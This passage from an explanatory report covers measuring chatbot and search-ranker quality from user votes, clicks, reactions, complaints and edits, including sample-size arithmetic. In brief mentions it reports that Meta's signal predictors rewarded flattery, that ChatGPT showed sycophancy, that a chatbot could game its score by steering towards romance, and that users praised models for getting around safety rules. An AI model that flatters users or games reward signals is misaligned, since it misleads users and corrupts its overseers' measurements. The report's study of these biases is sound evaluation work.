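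The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer that is one unit higher in citations on the study's normalised scale has a 55% chance of beating an otherwise even answer. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which gives a 58% chance for a one-unit difference. People favoured longer answers less on simple factual questions, where the length coefficient was 0.156.

The researchers also used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. It split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the page cited for it. The number of claims with supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and the number with irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.273. Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

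Miroyan and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. A model that searches more widely may write a better answer and also add more irrelevant links, so users could be rewarding the better answer rather than the links. Still, the two coefficients are so close that votes can't serve as a check on the sources.

In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers voted on scientific answers, the coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039. The site had put all answers into a standard format before people voted, which may have made citations less influential. The voters also knew their fields better than most visitors to a public website.

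*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from the same site and found that people preferred fewer citations. When the gap in citation count grew by one standard deviation (a typical amount), the answer with more citations became 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. Answers that drew on a wider mix of sources became 1.8 points more likely to win. Unlike the earlier analysis, this one held the variety of sources constant. A simple citation count mixes a liking for varied sources with a dislike of seeing the same few cited repeatedly, and the same person may have both.

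In a second, much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that experts penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list. Both these experts and the voters on the first site had access to the cited sources. A company that wants votes to reflect the quality of sources could make the sources easier to check, for example by showing the relevant passage beside each claim, although some users may not read it.

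### Controlling for length and style

A company can try to subtract the effect of appearance after the vote. This is called style control, and it adds another term to the formula:

P(left wins) = σ(left model's score − right model's score + γ × style difference)

The style difference might be how much longer the left answer is. The coefficient γ measures how much that difference changes the odds of winning, and the company estimates γ and the models' scores together from the votes. It can separate a model's quality from the length of its answers because that length varies. Even if A usually writes more than B, some pairs will have answers of similar length or a longer answer from B, and those pairs help the company make the separation. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the company couldn't separate the two using only the votes between A and B.

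Suppose A wins 58% of its comparisons with B, and A's answers are always one unit longer on the scale used in Search Arena. The length coefficient estimated from votes on other models is 0.334. A 58% win rate corresponds to a difference of 0.32 in the formula, so length accounts for all of it, and the models are about even after style control.

Controlling for features of the answers, such as length, changes some real rankings more than others. In an early analysis of about 7,000 Search Arena votes in 2025, Arena, the organisation behind the website, controlled for length, citation count and the type of source. The top six models lost points, while the others' scores hardly changed. When Arena controlled only for citation count, several models shared the same rank. In Copilot Arena, Chi and colleagues controlled for length and speed, and only models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

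The main objection to style control is that style can be part of quality. An answer about a medicine may be longer because it includes a warning the user needs. Style control subtracts the average benefit of that much extra text, so the better answer loses some of the credit it deserves. Formatting can be useful too. For example, a table is a better way to compare four phones than a long paragraph.

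Citation counts show how difficult it is to separate appearance from quality. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that people who compared literature reviews consistently gave higher scores to those with more citations, and it describes this as a visual bias. But one of its examples is a review with only five citations, which the paper itself calls far too few. A literature review should cover the literature, so the voters had a good reason to give that one a lower score.

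A coefficient can also reflect something other than the feature it is named after. Slower models in Copilot Arena did slightly worse after style control, although the uncertainty range reached zero. Users saw both suggestions together and couldn't tell which had taken longer, so the delay itself can't have influenced their choice between them. If the effect is real, slower models must have differed in some other way.

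Randomising the appearance gives better evidence than controlling for it afterwards. Arena randomly showed some answers in the model maker's own citation format and others in a standard one, so better models didn't get one format more often than the other. The standard format gave a small advantage, with a coefficient of 0.044, and the ranking barely changed. The same method would work for headings or bullet points, as long as the software can change them without changing the words.

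Length is harder to randomise because cutting words usually cuts content. A company can still ask both models for answers of about the same length. Zarei and colleagues did this for news summaries, sending drafts back until they were close to a tenth of the article's length. The average difference in length between winning and losing summaries fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. The judges were language models, but the method would work equally well before a human vote. However, it tests how well models write at a fixed length, so a model gets no credit for writing more when a longer answer would be better.

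A length correction from one product may be wrong for another. Hou and colleagues found no reliable preference for longer answers in the larger of their two sets of votes on scientific answers. In the smaller set, an answer was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win when its lead in length was one standard deviation larger. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that people asking a chatbot about code preferred shorter explanations, while model judges preferred longer ones. A company that applied Search Arena's length correction to a programming assistant could penalise long answers that users already disliked.

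The uncorrected win rate shows which answers users choose as the models normally write them, and the corrected one roughly estimates which they would choose if the styles were similar. A company deciding which model to release should look at both. If a new model's lead disappears after controlling for length, the company can instruct the old model to write longer answers and run the comparison again. If the old model catches up, the company may not need the new one.

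## Reading reactions, follow-ups and edits as feedback

A fair comparison still needs a rule for credit assignment, which turns user actions into points for one system or the other. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* identifies this rule and merging the two lists as the key components of interleaving. The simplest rule gives every click one point. But a click on a page the user closes at once is worse evidence than a click on a page the user reads to the end, and chatbot signals differ in value even more.

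### Clicks that deserve more weight

Someone who clicks three results has often rejected the first two and stopped at the third because it answered the question. In 2012, Chapelle and colleagues gave an example in which the last of three clicks goes to the better ranker 60% of the time and the other two are random. A test that counts only the last click needs about 92 searches before the expected lead is statistically significant at the 95% level. Counting all three clicks raises that to about 284, because the first two add only random variation.

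A company doesn't have to guess which clicks matter. It can take pairs of rankers whose order it already knows and look for the weights that make the better ranker win most clearly. Each search gets a score, which is the weighted clicks for one ranker minus the weighted clicks for the other. The aim is to make this number as large as possible:

test statistic = average score × √(number of searches) / standard deviation of the scores

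Weights help if they raise the average score or make scores vary less between searches. On data from arXiv, Chapelle and colleagues found that learned weights multiplied the test statistic by a median of 1.37. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of searches, so this is like having 1.37² ≈ 1.88 times as much data. A test that needed 100 searches without the weights would need about 53 with them.

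Dwell time, which is how long a user stays on a page after clicking, also helps to separate good clicks from bad ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-trained Language Model for Web-scale Retrieval in Baidu Search*, tested two additions to Baidu's search engine with balanced interleaving. One addition found more candidate pages by meaning, and the other filtered the candidates. The researchers scored each test twice, once with equal credit for every click and once with more credit for longer visits. These are the new system's leads, in percentage points above a 50% win rate:

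| Addition and type of query | Equal credit | Credit weighted by dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding pages, random queries | 0.368 | 0.281 |
| Finding pages, rare queries | 0.992 | 0.783 |
| Filtering pages, random queries | 0.112 | 0.226 |
| Filtering pages, rare queries | 0.274 | 0.454 |

Both additions beat the old system under either rule, so dwell time made no difference to whether Baidu should release them. But on random queries, the first addition's lead over the old system was more than three times the second's with equal credit, and only about 1.2 times with dwell time. That change could matter to a team deciding what to work on next.

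Dwell time is sometimes misleading too. Someone may leave a page after five seconds because it gave the phone number they wanted, or stay for several minutes looking for something that isn't there. Dwell time would be a worse measure for chatbots, because a longer answer takes longer to read and would get more credit even if a shorter one was just as good.

### What users do with an answer

Chatbot makers have many other actions to choose from. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five of them for Meta's AI characters: sending another message within ten minutes, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" reaction and a written comment. Other products also record copying and editing. Each signal comes from a different set of users, and its absence can mean several things:

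| Signal | What it records | Who tends to give it | What silence may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb or emoji | Approval or disapproval of one message | People with strong feelings | No strong opinion, or a user who never reacts |
| Another message soon afterwards | The conversation went on | People with time or an unfinished task | The user got the answer, or gave up |
| Copied answer | The user took the text elsewhere | People who need the text for something | The answer was bad, or reading it was enough |
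| Complaint in a follow-up | What was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | People who notice the error and still want help | No error, an unnoticed error, or a user who left |
| Edit to the model's work | The exact change the user wanted | People who are about to use the work | The work was fine, or nobody checked it |

Edits give the most detail. If a model drafts a ten-line email and the user rewrites one line before sending it, the company learns which line was wrong and what the user wanted instead. The user also made the change for their own benefit, as with a click on a search result. Cursor, which makes a code editor, rewards its model for making edits that users keep. An undone edit is usually clearer evidence than a kept one, because undoing takes an action, while a programmer can keep a faulty edit without reading it.

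### Reading silence

Most users give no rating at all, and those who do are a skewed sample. Let *q* be the share of users who are satisfied. Let *u* be the chance that a satisfied user gives a thumbs-up, and *d* the chance that a dissatisfied one gives a thumbs-down. The share of ratings that are positive is then:

q × u / (q × u + (1 − q) × d)

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users rate the answer, the company gets 8 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs. Only 29% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users were satisfied. The company can't tell from these counts whether most users were satisfied, because it would get the same counts if 29% were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to respond.

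Real products may have errors this large. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a product where the ratings implied that 34% of interactions were good and a corrected estimate gave 83%. The example comes from a filing about the correction method of their employer, Cisco, so nobody has checked the 83% against a full set of judgements.

If some topics attract more ratings than others, the company can make a simple partial correction by working out the quality for each topic and then weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. Suppose programming makes up 20% of conversations but 80% of ratings, and 30% of its ratings are positive. Recipes make up the rest of both, and 90% of their ratings are positive. The raw average is 42% positive, while the reweighted average is 78%.

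Reweighting doesn't help if dissatisfied users are more likely to respond within each topic. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this with a public set of answers that GPT-4 had scored. The raw average differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Corrections that assumed little about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points, while one that started with rough knowledge of those rates was off by 4 to 13.

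Morandi and Viswanathan say a company can learn the necessary facts from its feedback counts. This seems optimistic, because different combinations of quality and response rates can produce the same counts. It would be safer to have paid readers judge a random sample of conversations, including those without ratings.

Comparing two models by their thumbs-up share avoids some of the problem, because the same skew affects both. In the example above, raising satisfaction from 80% to 82% would raise the thumbs-up share from 28.6% to 31.3%. But if a new model were just friendlier, so that satisfaction stayed at 80% while 1.2% of satisfied users gave a thumbs-up instead of 1%, the share would rise to 32.4%, which is more than the real improvement would raise it.

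Silence is even harder to interpret when the product records only approval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as their example. They divide users into four groups by whether they liked the answer and whether they were in a position to act on it. Only users who meet both conditions will copy the answer, so the other three groups look identical in the log.

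People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual chat. Suppose 80% of users like the answer in both settings, and only users who like an answer copy it. If half of those users copy factual answers, there is still a 67% chance that a user who didn't copy one liked it. If only 2% copy chat replies, that chance is 79.7%, almost the same as the original 80%. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad would therefore score chat replies lower than factual answers, even though users like both equally often.

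Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate whether users liked an answer and another to estimate whether they were likely to act. They prove that the method is unbiased if its estimated group probabilities are correct, but these are hard to estimate. For example, a 40% copy rate could mean that 80% of users liked the answer and 50% of those copied it, or that 50% liked it and 80% of those copied it. The experiments simulated copying on existing datasets of ratings, so they don't show how well the method separates these cases with real users.

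### Four biases in Meta's user signals

In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that two of their signals, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, produced win rates similar to those from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. The scores rose from version 7 to version 12, but engagement fell when Meta tried version 12 on users, which makes the agreement with the reward model less reassuring. The researchers also found four biases in the signals.

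Users often react late. For example, a chatbot may ask about someone's budget before planning a trip, and the user then gives a thumbs-up to the finished plan but not to the question that improved it. The models that predicted thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they and the chatbot are thanking each other and saying goodnight. Flattery is common at that point, so the predictors learned to reward it. Nie and colleagues connect this to a problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

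The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied by task, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore predict reactions well by recognising the task, without judging the answer. A chatbot trained on such a predictor could raise its score by steering conversations towards romance.

The last bias is that an answer gets credit for earlier turns. A user who was already delighted may still give a dull reply a thumbs-up. The predictors relied too much on signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

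Comparing several answers to the same message removes part of the problem, because the task and the earlier turns are the same for every answer and can't favour one over another. Interleaving similarly compares two rankers on the same query. Nie and colleagues now use the signals this way, as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. But the first two biases remain, because they come from properties of the answer itself, such as length or flattery.

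### Are complaints in follow-up messages useful?

Two studies of follow-up messages as feedback reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call this feedback a noisy learning signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that it contains information that models miss. Both studies count a message as negative feedback if the user repeats or rephrases a request, points out an error, with or without correcting it, or asks for clarification.

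Feedback in this broad sense is common. Liu and colleagues read 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, and found it in 30 of the 34 second messages. Praise was rare and sometimes given for undesirable behavior. In LMSYS, a collection from a website where people test chatbots, many users praised a model for getting around its safety rules, so a company that rewarded all praise would encourage this behavior.

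Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints help a model write better answers. They took 1,000 exchanges from each collection in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request. For one, the model was given only the request, and for the other it was also given the original answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the two. On the LMSYS exchanges, the answer that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't.

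They also trained two small models on new answers to 20,000 conversations. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on answers that used the complaints scored higher in three of four cases than models trained on answers that ignored them, and the fourth case was almost tied. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, the models trained using the complaints scored lower in all four cases. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

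Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether the model fixed the specific problem the user raised. They took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 difficult prompts and planted four kinds of error in them, such as swapping cause and effect or removing an essential step. This produced 2,000 answers with known mistakes, and a language model wrote a complaint about each. They also took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Two models, the stronger Gemini 3 Flash and the weaker Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer with and without the complaint.

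| Model and type of complaint | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Qwen3-8B fixed more of the planted errors when complaints were more detailed. It fixed 59.5% when a complaint indicated only that something was wrong, about 66% when the complaint named the problem, and 80.8% when it also gave the solution. A thumbs-down is like the vaguest of these complaints, so a company that stores only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings loses much of what an annoyed user could have told it.

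Next, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the two revisions without being shown the complaint. For the real complaints, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one with feedback 32.5%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then narrowed the comparison to cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose that revision in only 34% of the real cases and 54.6% of those with planted errors. Revisions without feedback more often improved the style, which seems to have influenced the judge's choices.

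The results are much more reliable for planted errors than for real complaints. With planted errors, human annotators agreed well with the model that decided whether a problem was fixed (kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). With real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so some of the judge's supposed mistakes may have been correct choices. The test also favors revisions that follow the complaint, which is misleading if the user was wrong.

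The newer study gives a good reason to doubt the 19% win rate in the older one, because a judge that isn't shown the complaint may miss a real correction. This explains the 48% figure less well, since the reward model was given the complaint in that test. It also doesn't explain why training on answers that used the complaints did better on one benchmark and worse on the other when GPT-4 judged both.

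The two studies mostly address different questions. A complaint can help a model fix one answer without teaching it to write better first answers for other people. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next answer should be vegan, but other people asking for pasta may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove such personal requests, and it kept only 47.9% of the complaints. Liu and colleagues didn't filter out such requests this way, and they suggest that guessing at unstated wishes may have made their models worse at following clear instructions.

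Some of the noise may also have come from errors in detecting feedback. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to pick out feedback from large numbers of messages. When they checked it against fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. A better detector might have produced better training data from the same users.

Both studies are therefore compatible with using complaints to find and repair errors, but the older one gives a reason not to train on all of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefits to carry over to training, but they did no training, so this is still untested. Their results also suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a language model to decide which complaints are worth keeping. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.7% of the time about errors it could fix by itself, but 72.2% of the time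 about errors it could fix only with help.

### Testing a signal before trusting it

A company can test its signals in the same way that search researchers learned click weights, using pairs of models whose order it knows from other evidence:

1. Collect pairs in which one model is clearly better. Paid experts can establish the order, or the company can make a model worse on purpose, for example by giving it outdated documents.
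2. Show both models to similar users and record every signal, including how many users gave none.
3. Use some of the pairs to learn the weights that give the largest test statistic in favour of the better models.
4. Fix the weights and apply them to the remaining pairs, which should involve different models.
5. Count how often the better model wins, and how much data the weighted score needs compared with the best single signal.

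A weak signal can make a test worse if the company gives it the same weight as a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each comparison produces two independent signals, which answer the user copies and which one gets an emoji. The better model gets the copy 60% of the time and the emoji 52% of the time. Compared with using copies alone, weighting the two signals equally would increase the data needed by about 42%, while giving the copy five times as much weight as the emoji would reduce it by about 4%.

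A company needs the separate test pairs because it may have more signals than pairs. With ten signals and six pairs, it can almost always find weights that put all six in the right order, even if the signals are worthless. Predicting five new pairs correctly is much harder, since random guessing would succeed only about 3% of the time.

Some pairs should target known biases. For example, the company could instruct one copy of a model to end its answers with compliments and leave the other copy unchanged. If the flattering copy scores higher, the score probably has the ending bias that Meta found. A second pair could differ only in whether the model asks a clarifying question before starting a vague task, and experts could judge the final result. The known order should also reflect what helps users in the long term, which is harder to establish than what they like today.

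A signal that can detect a badly damaged model may still not detect the small differences between two good ones, so some test pairs should be as similar in quality as the models the company normally compares. The company should also repeat the test after changing the buttons or training a model on the signal, because either can change what the signal means.

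## Working out how many comparisons are needed

A company comparing two good models needs enough feedback to tell a real difference from luck. With too little, it may reject a small improvement, and Radlinski and Craswell point out that many small improvements can add up to a large one. In search, interleaving usually finds the better ranker with much less data than absolute metrics need. The reduction is smaller for chatbots because most users never vote.

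### Evidence from live search engines

In 2008, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested interleaving on rankers whose order of quality they knew because they had deliberately made some worse. They used the search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. One version ignored whether a search term appeared in the title or elsewhere in the paper, and an even worse version also shuffled the top results. In a separate test, they swapped two or four of the top results with lower ones. Each test gave three pairs of rankers with a known order, six in all.

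Balanced and team-draft interleaving both ordered all six pairs correctly. The researchers also calculated eight absolute metrics, including clicks per query and how often users rewrote their query or left without clicking. None ordered all six pairs correctly. Some might have done so with more data, but the traffic of an academic search engine was enough for interleaving.

In 2012, Chapelle and colleagues compared interleaving with absolute metrics at Yahoo, using expert judgements of the results as the standard. Interleaving had a correlation of 0.69 with those judgements, while the best absolute metric had a correlation of 0.43. Interleaving also usually needed less than a tenth as many queries to give a reliable result.

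Radlinski and Craswell's experiments at Bing show how much data is needed to detect small differences between rankers. They tested five pairs of rankers from normal development, three with large changes and two with small ones. For most pairs, they logged about 220,000 searches with clicks. They sampled these searches at random and counted how often the same ranker won in the sample as in the full data. This happened 60% to 80% of the time with 1,000 searches and about 95% of the time with about 50,000. To be equally reliable, paid judges had to rate the results of about 5,000 queries for the large changes and more than 10,000 for the small ones.

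Many of the clicks at Bing were on results that both rankers had put at the top, so they added only noise. For one of the small changes, which mainly affected rare queries, only 7.1% of searches had a click below the part of the list that the rankers shared. Ignoring clicks on the shared part keeps the expected lead the same and reduces the noise. This would cut the number of searches needed by a factor of about 14 (1/0.071) for this change, and by about 2.5 for the largest change, where the share was 40.3%.

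Airbnb has a stronger reason to test with less data, because its users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* reports that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test to detect a similar difference. In one trial, Airbnb's engineers built a ranker that moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, while interleaving detected the drop in bookings with one day of data from a fraction of the traffic.

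The engineers also compared 29 interleaving results with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same rankers. The two methods agreed on which ranker was better 82% of the time, and the sizes of the differences had a correlation of 0.6. Some disagreement is inevitable because A/B results also contain random error, but one clear case involved a new ranker that moved some listings up to serve a second goal, even though users were slightly less likely to book them. Bookings stayed level in the A/B test. In the interleaved list, users saw those listings next to more attractive ones from the old ranker and booked the old ranker's listings instead.

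Side-by-side choices could exaggerate differences in the same way. Someone may be happy with a short answer until they see a more detailed one next to it. A very sensitive method can therefore measure a difference that has little effect in normal use.

### Where the saving comes from

People differ much more from each other than two good rankers do. One person may click five results per search and another only one. In an A/B test, the new ranker may look better just because its group has more people who click a lot. Interleaving shows the same person results from both rankers for the same query, so that person's habits affect both sides and mostly cancel out.

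Suppose each user gives a system a score, such as the number of clicks. Let σ be the standard deviation of these scores, which measures how much they vary between users. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores that the same user would give the two systems. With *N* users in total, the variance of the measured difference is:

A/B test: 4σ² / N

Both systems shown to every user: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / N

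The A/B test therefore needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many users. If the two scores are unrelated, it needs twice as many, because each user tests only one system. If the correlation is 0.9, it needs 20 times as many, and at 0.96, 50 times as many. Airbnb's fiftyfold saving doesn't prove that its correlation is this high, since its two methods also count bookings differently.

Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, identify another source of the saving. On an interleaved page, a good result from one ranker can satisfy the user, who then leaves without clicking the other ranker's results. They prove that interleaving makes fewer errors than an A/B test under two conditions:

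- One ranker's results are more relevant on average and get more clicks.
- Users look at fewer results when the better ranker on the page is more relevant, because they find what they want and leave.

They also prove that the two methods are equally efficient if users look at results equally often in every case, regardless of relevance.

One setting in the numerical analysis shows how large the effect can be. The chance that a user looks at a result is 1/(1 + 100x), where *x* is the relevance of the better ranker on the page. Ranker A has a relevance of 1 and ranker B has 0.2. When each ranker has its own page, users click 1/101 = 0.99% of A's results and 0.2/21 = 0.95% of B's, a difference that is very hard to detect. When both share a page, users still click 0.99% of A's results but only 0.2/101 = 0.20% of B's. This is an extreme case, because users almost always leave early. In simulations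 with data from search experiments, interleaving also had a large advantage when users left after finding a relevant result, but little or none when they clicked everything relevant.

The proof of equal efficiency leaves out the benefit of showing both rankers' results to the same person. Iizuka and colleagues add the variances of the two click counts as if the counts were unrelated, but someone who clicks a lot tends to click on both rankers' results. Interleaving should therefore still have some advantage when users don't leave early. The proof also assumes that the two rankers have no results in common, which is unusual.

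Side-by-side choices have both advantages, because the same user judges two answers to the same prompt and a vote for one counts against the other. This part of the search evidence carries over to chatbots.

### How many votes a chatbot needs

Before a test, the company has to decide how much risk of error it will accept. A common choice is 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that if the models are equal, there is a 5% chance of declaring a winner anyway. The second means that if one model really is better by a chosen amount, there is an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of votes needed is then:

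n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² ≈ 1.96 / δ²

Here δ is the win rate minus 0.5. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The variance of one vote is 0.25 when the models are nearly equal. The final constant is also 1.96 by coincidence.

| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |
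| 50.2% | 490,000 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. The lead in the last row is realistic, because the smallest improvement to Meta's AI characters was about that size.

A large difference between two systems takes few votes to detect. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of systems with a gap of at least 0.1 in human votes. For 15 of these pairs, 25 human votes were enough to show which system people preferred in at least 95% of samples. Another seven pairs needed 50 votes, and the last needed 100. Two language model judges needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairs, but a third, Sonnet 5.5, failed to reach the human verdict on six pairs at any sample size tested. Collecting more verdicts reduces random error but doesn't correct a judge's bias toward the wrong system.

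Getting the direction right 95% of the time also takes about a third as many votes as reaching 5% significance with 80% power, which helps to explain the Bing results. The smallest lead there was 0.4 percentage points. Getting its direction right 95% of the time takes about 42,000 searches, close to the 50,000 that Radlinski and Craswell found. Reaching 5% significance with 80% power would take about 122,500.

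Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena using 90% power, which changes the constant in the formula from 1.96 to 2.63. Among pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied votes, the median lead was 32 points, which takes 26 votes to detect. For the closest tenth of pairs, the lead was 8.2 points or less, which takes at least 395 votes to detect. A public website compares models of very different quality, while a company often compares a model with its own previous version, so the company should expect smaller leads and need more votes.

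Lee suggests estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting it into the formula. One of Lee's examples has a 56% win rate after 50 votes, which implies the full test needs about 731 votes. But the margin of error on 50 votes is about 14 points, so the true win rate could easily be 50% or 65%. A pilot this small can identify a very large difference but is a poor way to plan a test for a small one. It is safer to choose the smallest improvement that would justify releasing the new model and collect enough votes to detect it.

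A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two systems are equal. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (Türkmen and Hienert, 2026) used team-draft interleaving to compare five recommendation systems on GESIS Search, a German search engine for social scientists. The recommendations got about 500 clicks a week, and testing all ten pairs took about 23 weeks. One system clearly beat another, with 56.6% of 1,359 clicks. Another pair finished at 49.7% to 50.3% after 1,219 clicks. The margin of error was 2.8 points, so either system could still be ahead by a meaningful amount. If the true split is 49.7% to 50.3%, detecting that lead would take about 218,000 clicks, or more than eight years at 500 a week.

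Türkmen and Hienert also found that pairs with weaker systems took longer to get the same number of clicks, probably because users ignored bad recommendations. A chatbot company could see the same pattern if users skip the vote when both answers are bad, so it should record how often users decline to vote as well as which answer wins.

Ties increase the number of votes needed as well. If a share *t* of votes are ties, and δ is the lead among the remaining votes, the total becomes:

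n = 1.96 / ((1 − t) × δ²)

*SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, asks visitors to its website to pick the sloppier of two texts or mark both. They marked both in 378 of 1,587 votes, or 24%. At that rate, a study that needs 4,900 votes that pick a single text has to collect about 6,400 in total.

### From votes to conversations

A chatbot company can't get 4,900 votes from 4,900 conversations. Suppose it shows two answers on 1% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, and half of the users who see two answers vote. The number of turns needed is:

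votes needed / (share of turns with two answers × share of those users who vote)

For a 52% win rate, this is 4,900 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 980,000 turns.

The alternative is an A/B test of thumbs-up ratings. Let *p* be the current share of answers that get a thumbs-up, and *d* the increase that the company wants to detect. With the same significance and power, the two groups together need about:

31.4 × p × (1 − p) / d² answers

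The constant 31.4 is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)². Suppose 1% of answers get a thumbs-up and the new model increases this by a twentieth, to 1.05%. The test then needs 31.4 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² ≈ 1.24 million answers.

A side-by-side test therefore needs about 4,900 votes, while the A/B test needs 1.24 million answers, about 250 times as many. Measured in turns, however, the A/B test is only about 1.3 times as large. Comparing votes with answers is also a little unfair, because most answers get no rating. The A/B test would collect roughly 12,700 thumbs-ups, only 2.6 times the number of votes.

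Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the order:

| Method | Assumptions | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | 52% win rate, two answers on 1% of turns, half of users vote | 980,000 |
| Side-by-side choice | The same, but 10% of users vote | 4.9 million |
| Side-by-side choice | The same as the first row, but two answers on 5% of turns | 196,000 |
| Side-by-side choice | The same as the first row, but a 51% win rate | 3.9 million |
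| A/B test of thumbs-ups | Rate rises from 1% to 1.05% | 1.24 million |
| A/B test of thumbs-ups | Rate rises from 1% to 1.1% | 311,000 |
| A/B test of thumbs-ups | Rate rises from 3% to 3.15% | 406,000 |
| A/B test of users sending another message | Rate rises from 50% to 51% | 78,500 |

For the last row, every turn provides data because the user either sends another message or doesn't, so a large sample is easy to collect. But another message is an ambiguous signal, and a larger sample doesn't make its meaning clearer.

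The table also can't show which method is better for a particular product, because a 52% win rate and a 5% rise in thumbs-ups may not represent the same improvement. A company can measure how the two correspond by running both tests on a few pairs of models. If models that win 52% of side-by-side choices typically increase thumbs-ups by 10%, the A/B test needs fewer turns than the side-by-side test under the assumptions in the first row. If they increase thumbs-ups by 2%, the A/B test needs 7.8 million turns.

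Interleaving collects more comparisons in search because it can run on every results page, and most users click as a normal part of searching. They may also click several results, giving more than one comparison per page. The chatbot in the example, by contrast, gets one vote per 200 turns. At Copilot Arena's rate of one vote per 390 suggestions, 4,900 votes would take about 1.9 million suggestions.

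Side-by-side choices also expose fewer people than an A/B test does to a new model that may turn out to be worse. In the example, the new model writes about 9,800 answers in the side-by-side comparison, where users always see the old model's answer too, and about 620,000 in the A/B test, where they see no alternative.

### Making A/B tests cheaper

The comparison above uses a basic A/B test. A common improvement is to adjust for how each user behaved before the test, so that a group doesn't look better just because its users were already more enthusiastic. If earlier and current behaviour have a correlation of *c*, this reduces the variance by a fraction *c*², so a correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the number of users needed. The adjustment would probably help less with thumbs-ups, because most users have given too few of them to predict the next one.

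Airbnb's engineers went further with a method they call counterfactual evaluation. Each user sees one ranker's list, as in an A/B test, but the other ranker also produces a list in the background. When the user books a listing, the engineers check where the other ranker would have put it. If the two positions differ by two places or less, the booking gives neither ranker any credit. Otherwise, the ranker that put the listing higher gets:

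credit = 1 − 0.9^(difference in position − 2)

If the user books the second listing and the other ranker would have put it tenth, the difference is eight and the credit is 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47. The method drops most bookings that give little information about the rankers, which removes much of the noise. One score of this kind needed about a hundredth of the traffic of an ordinary A/B test, and Airbnb's main score, which combines several, needed about a fifteenth. The method also avoids the mixed lists that made interleaving results misleading.

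Airbnb's method works because Airbnb can look up the booked listing in the other ranker's list. A chatbot company can save the answer another model would have written, but when a user likes the answer on the screen, the company can't tell from the saved answer whether the user would have liked that one more or less. It would have to predict that with a reward model, and the result would depend on the reward model's accuracy.

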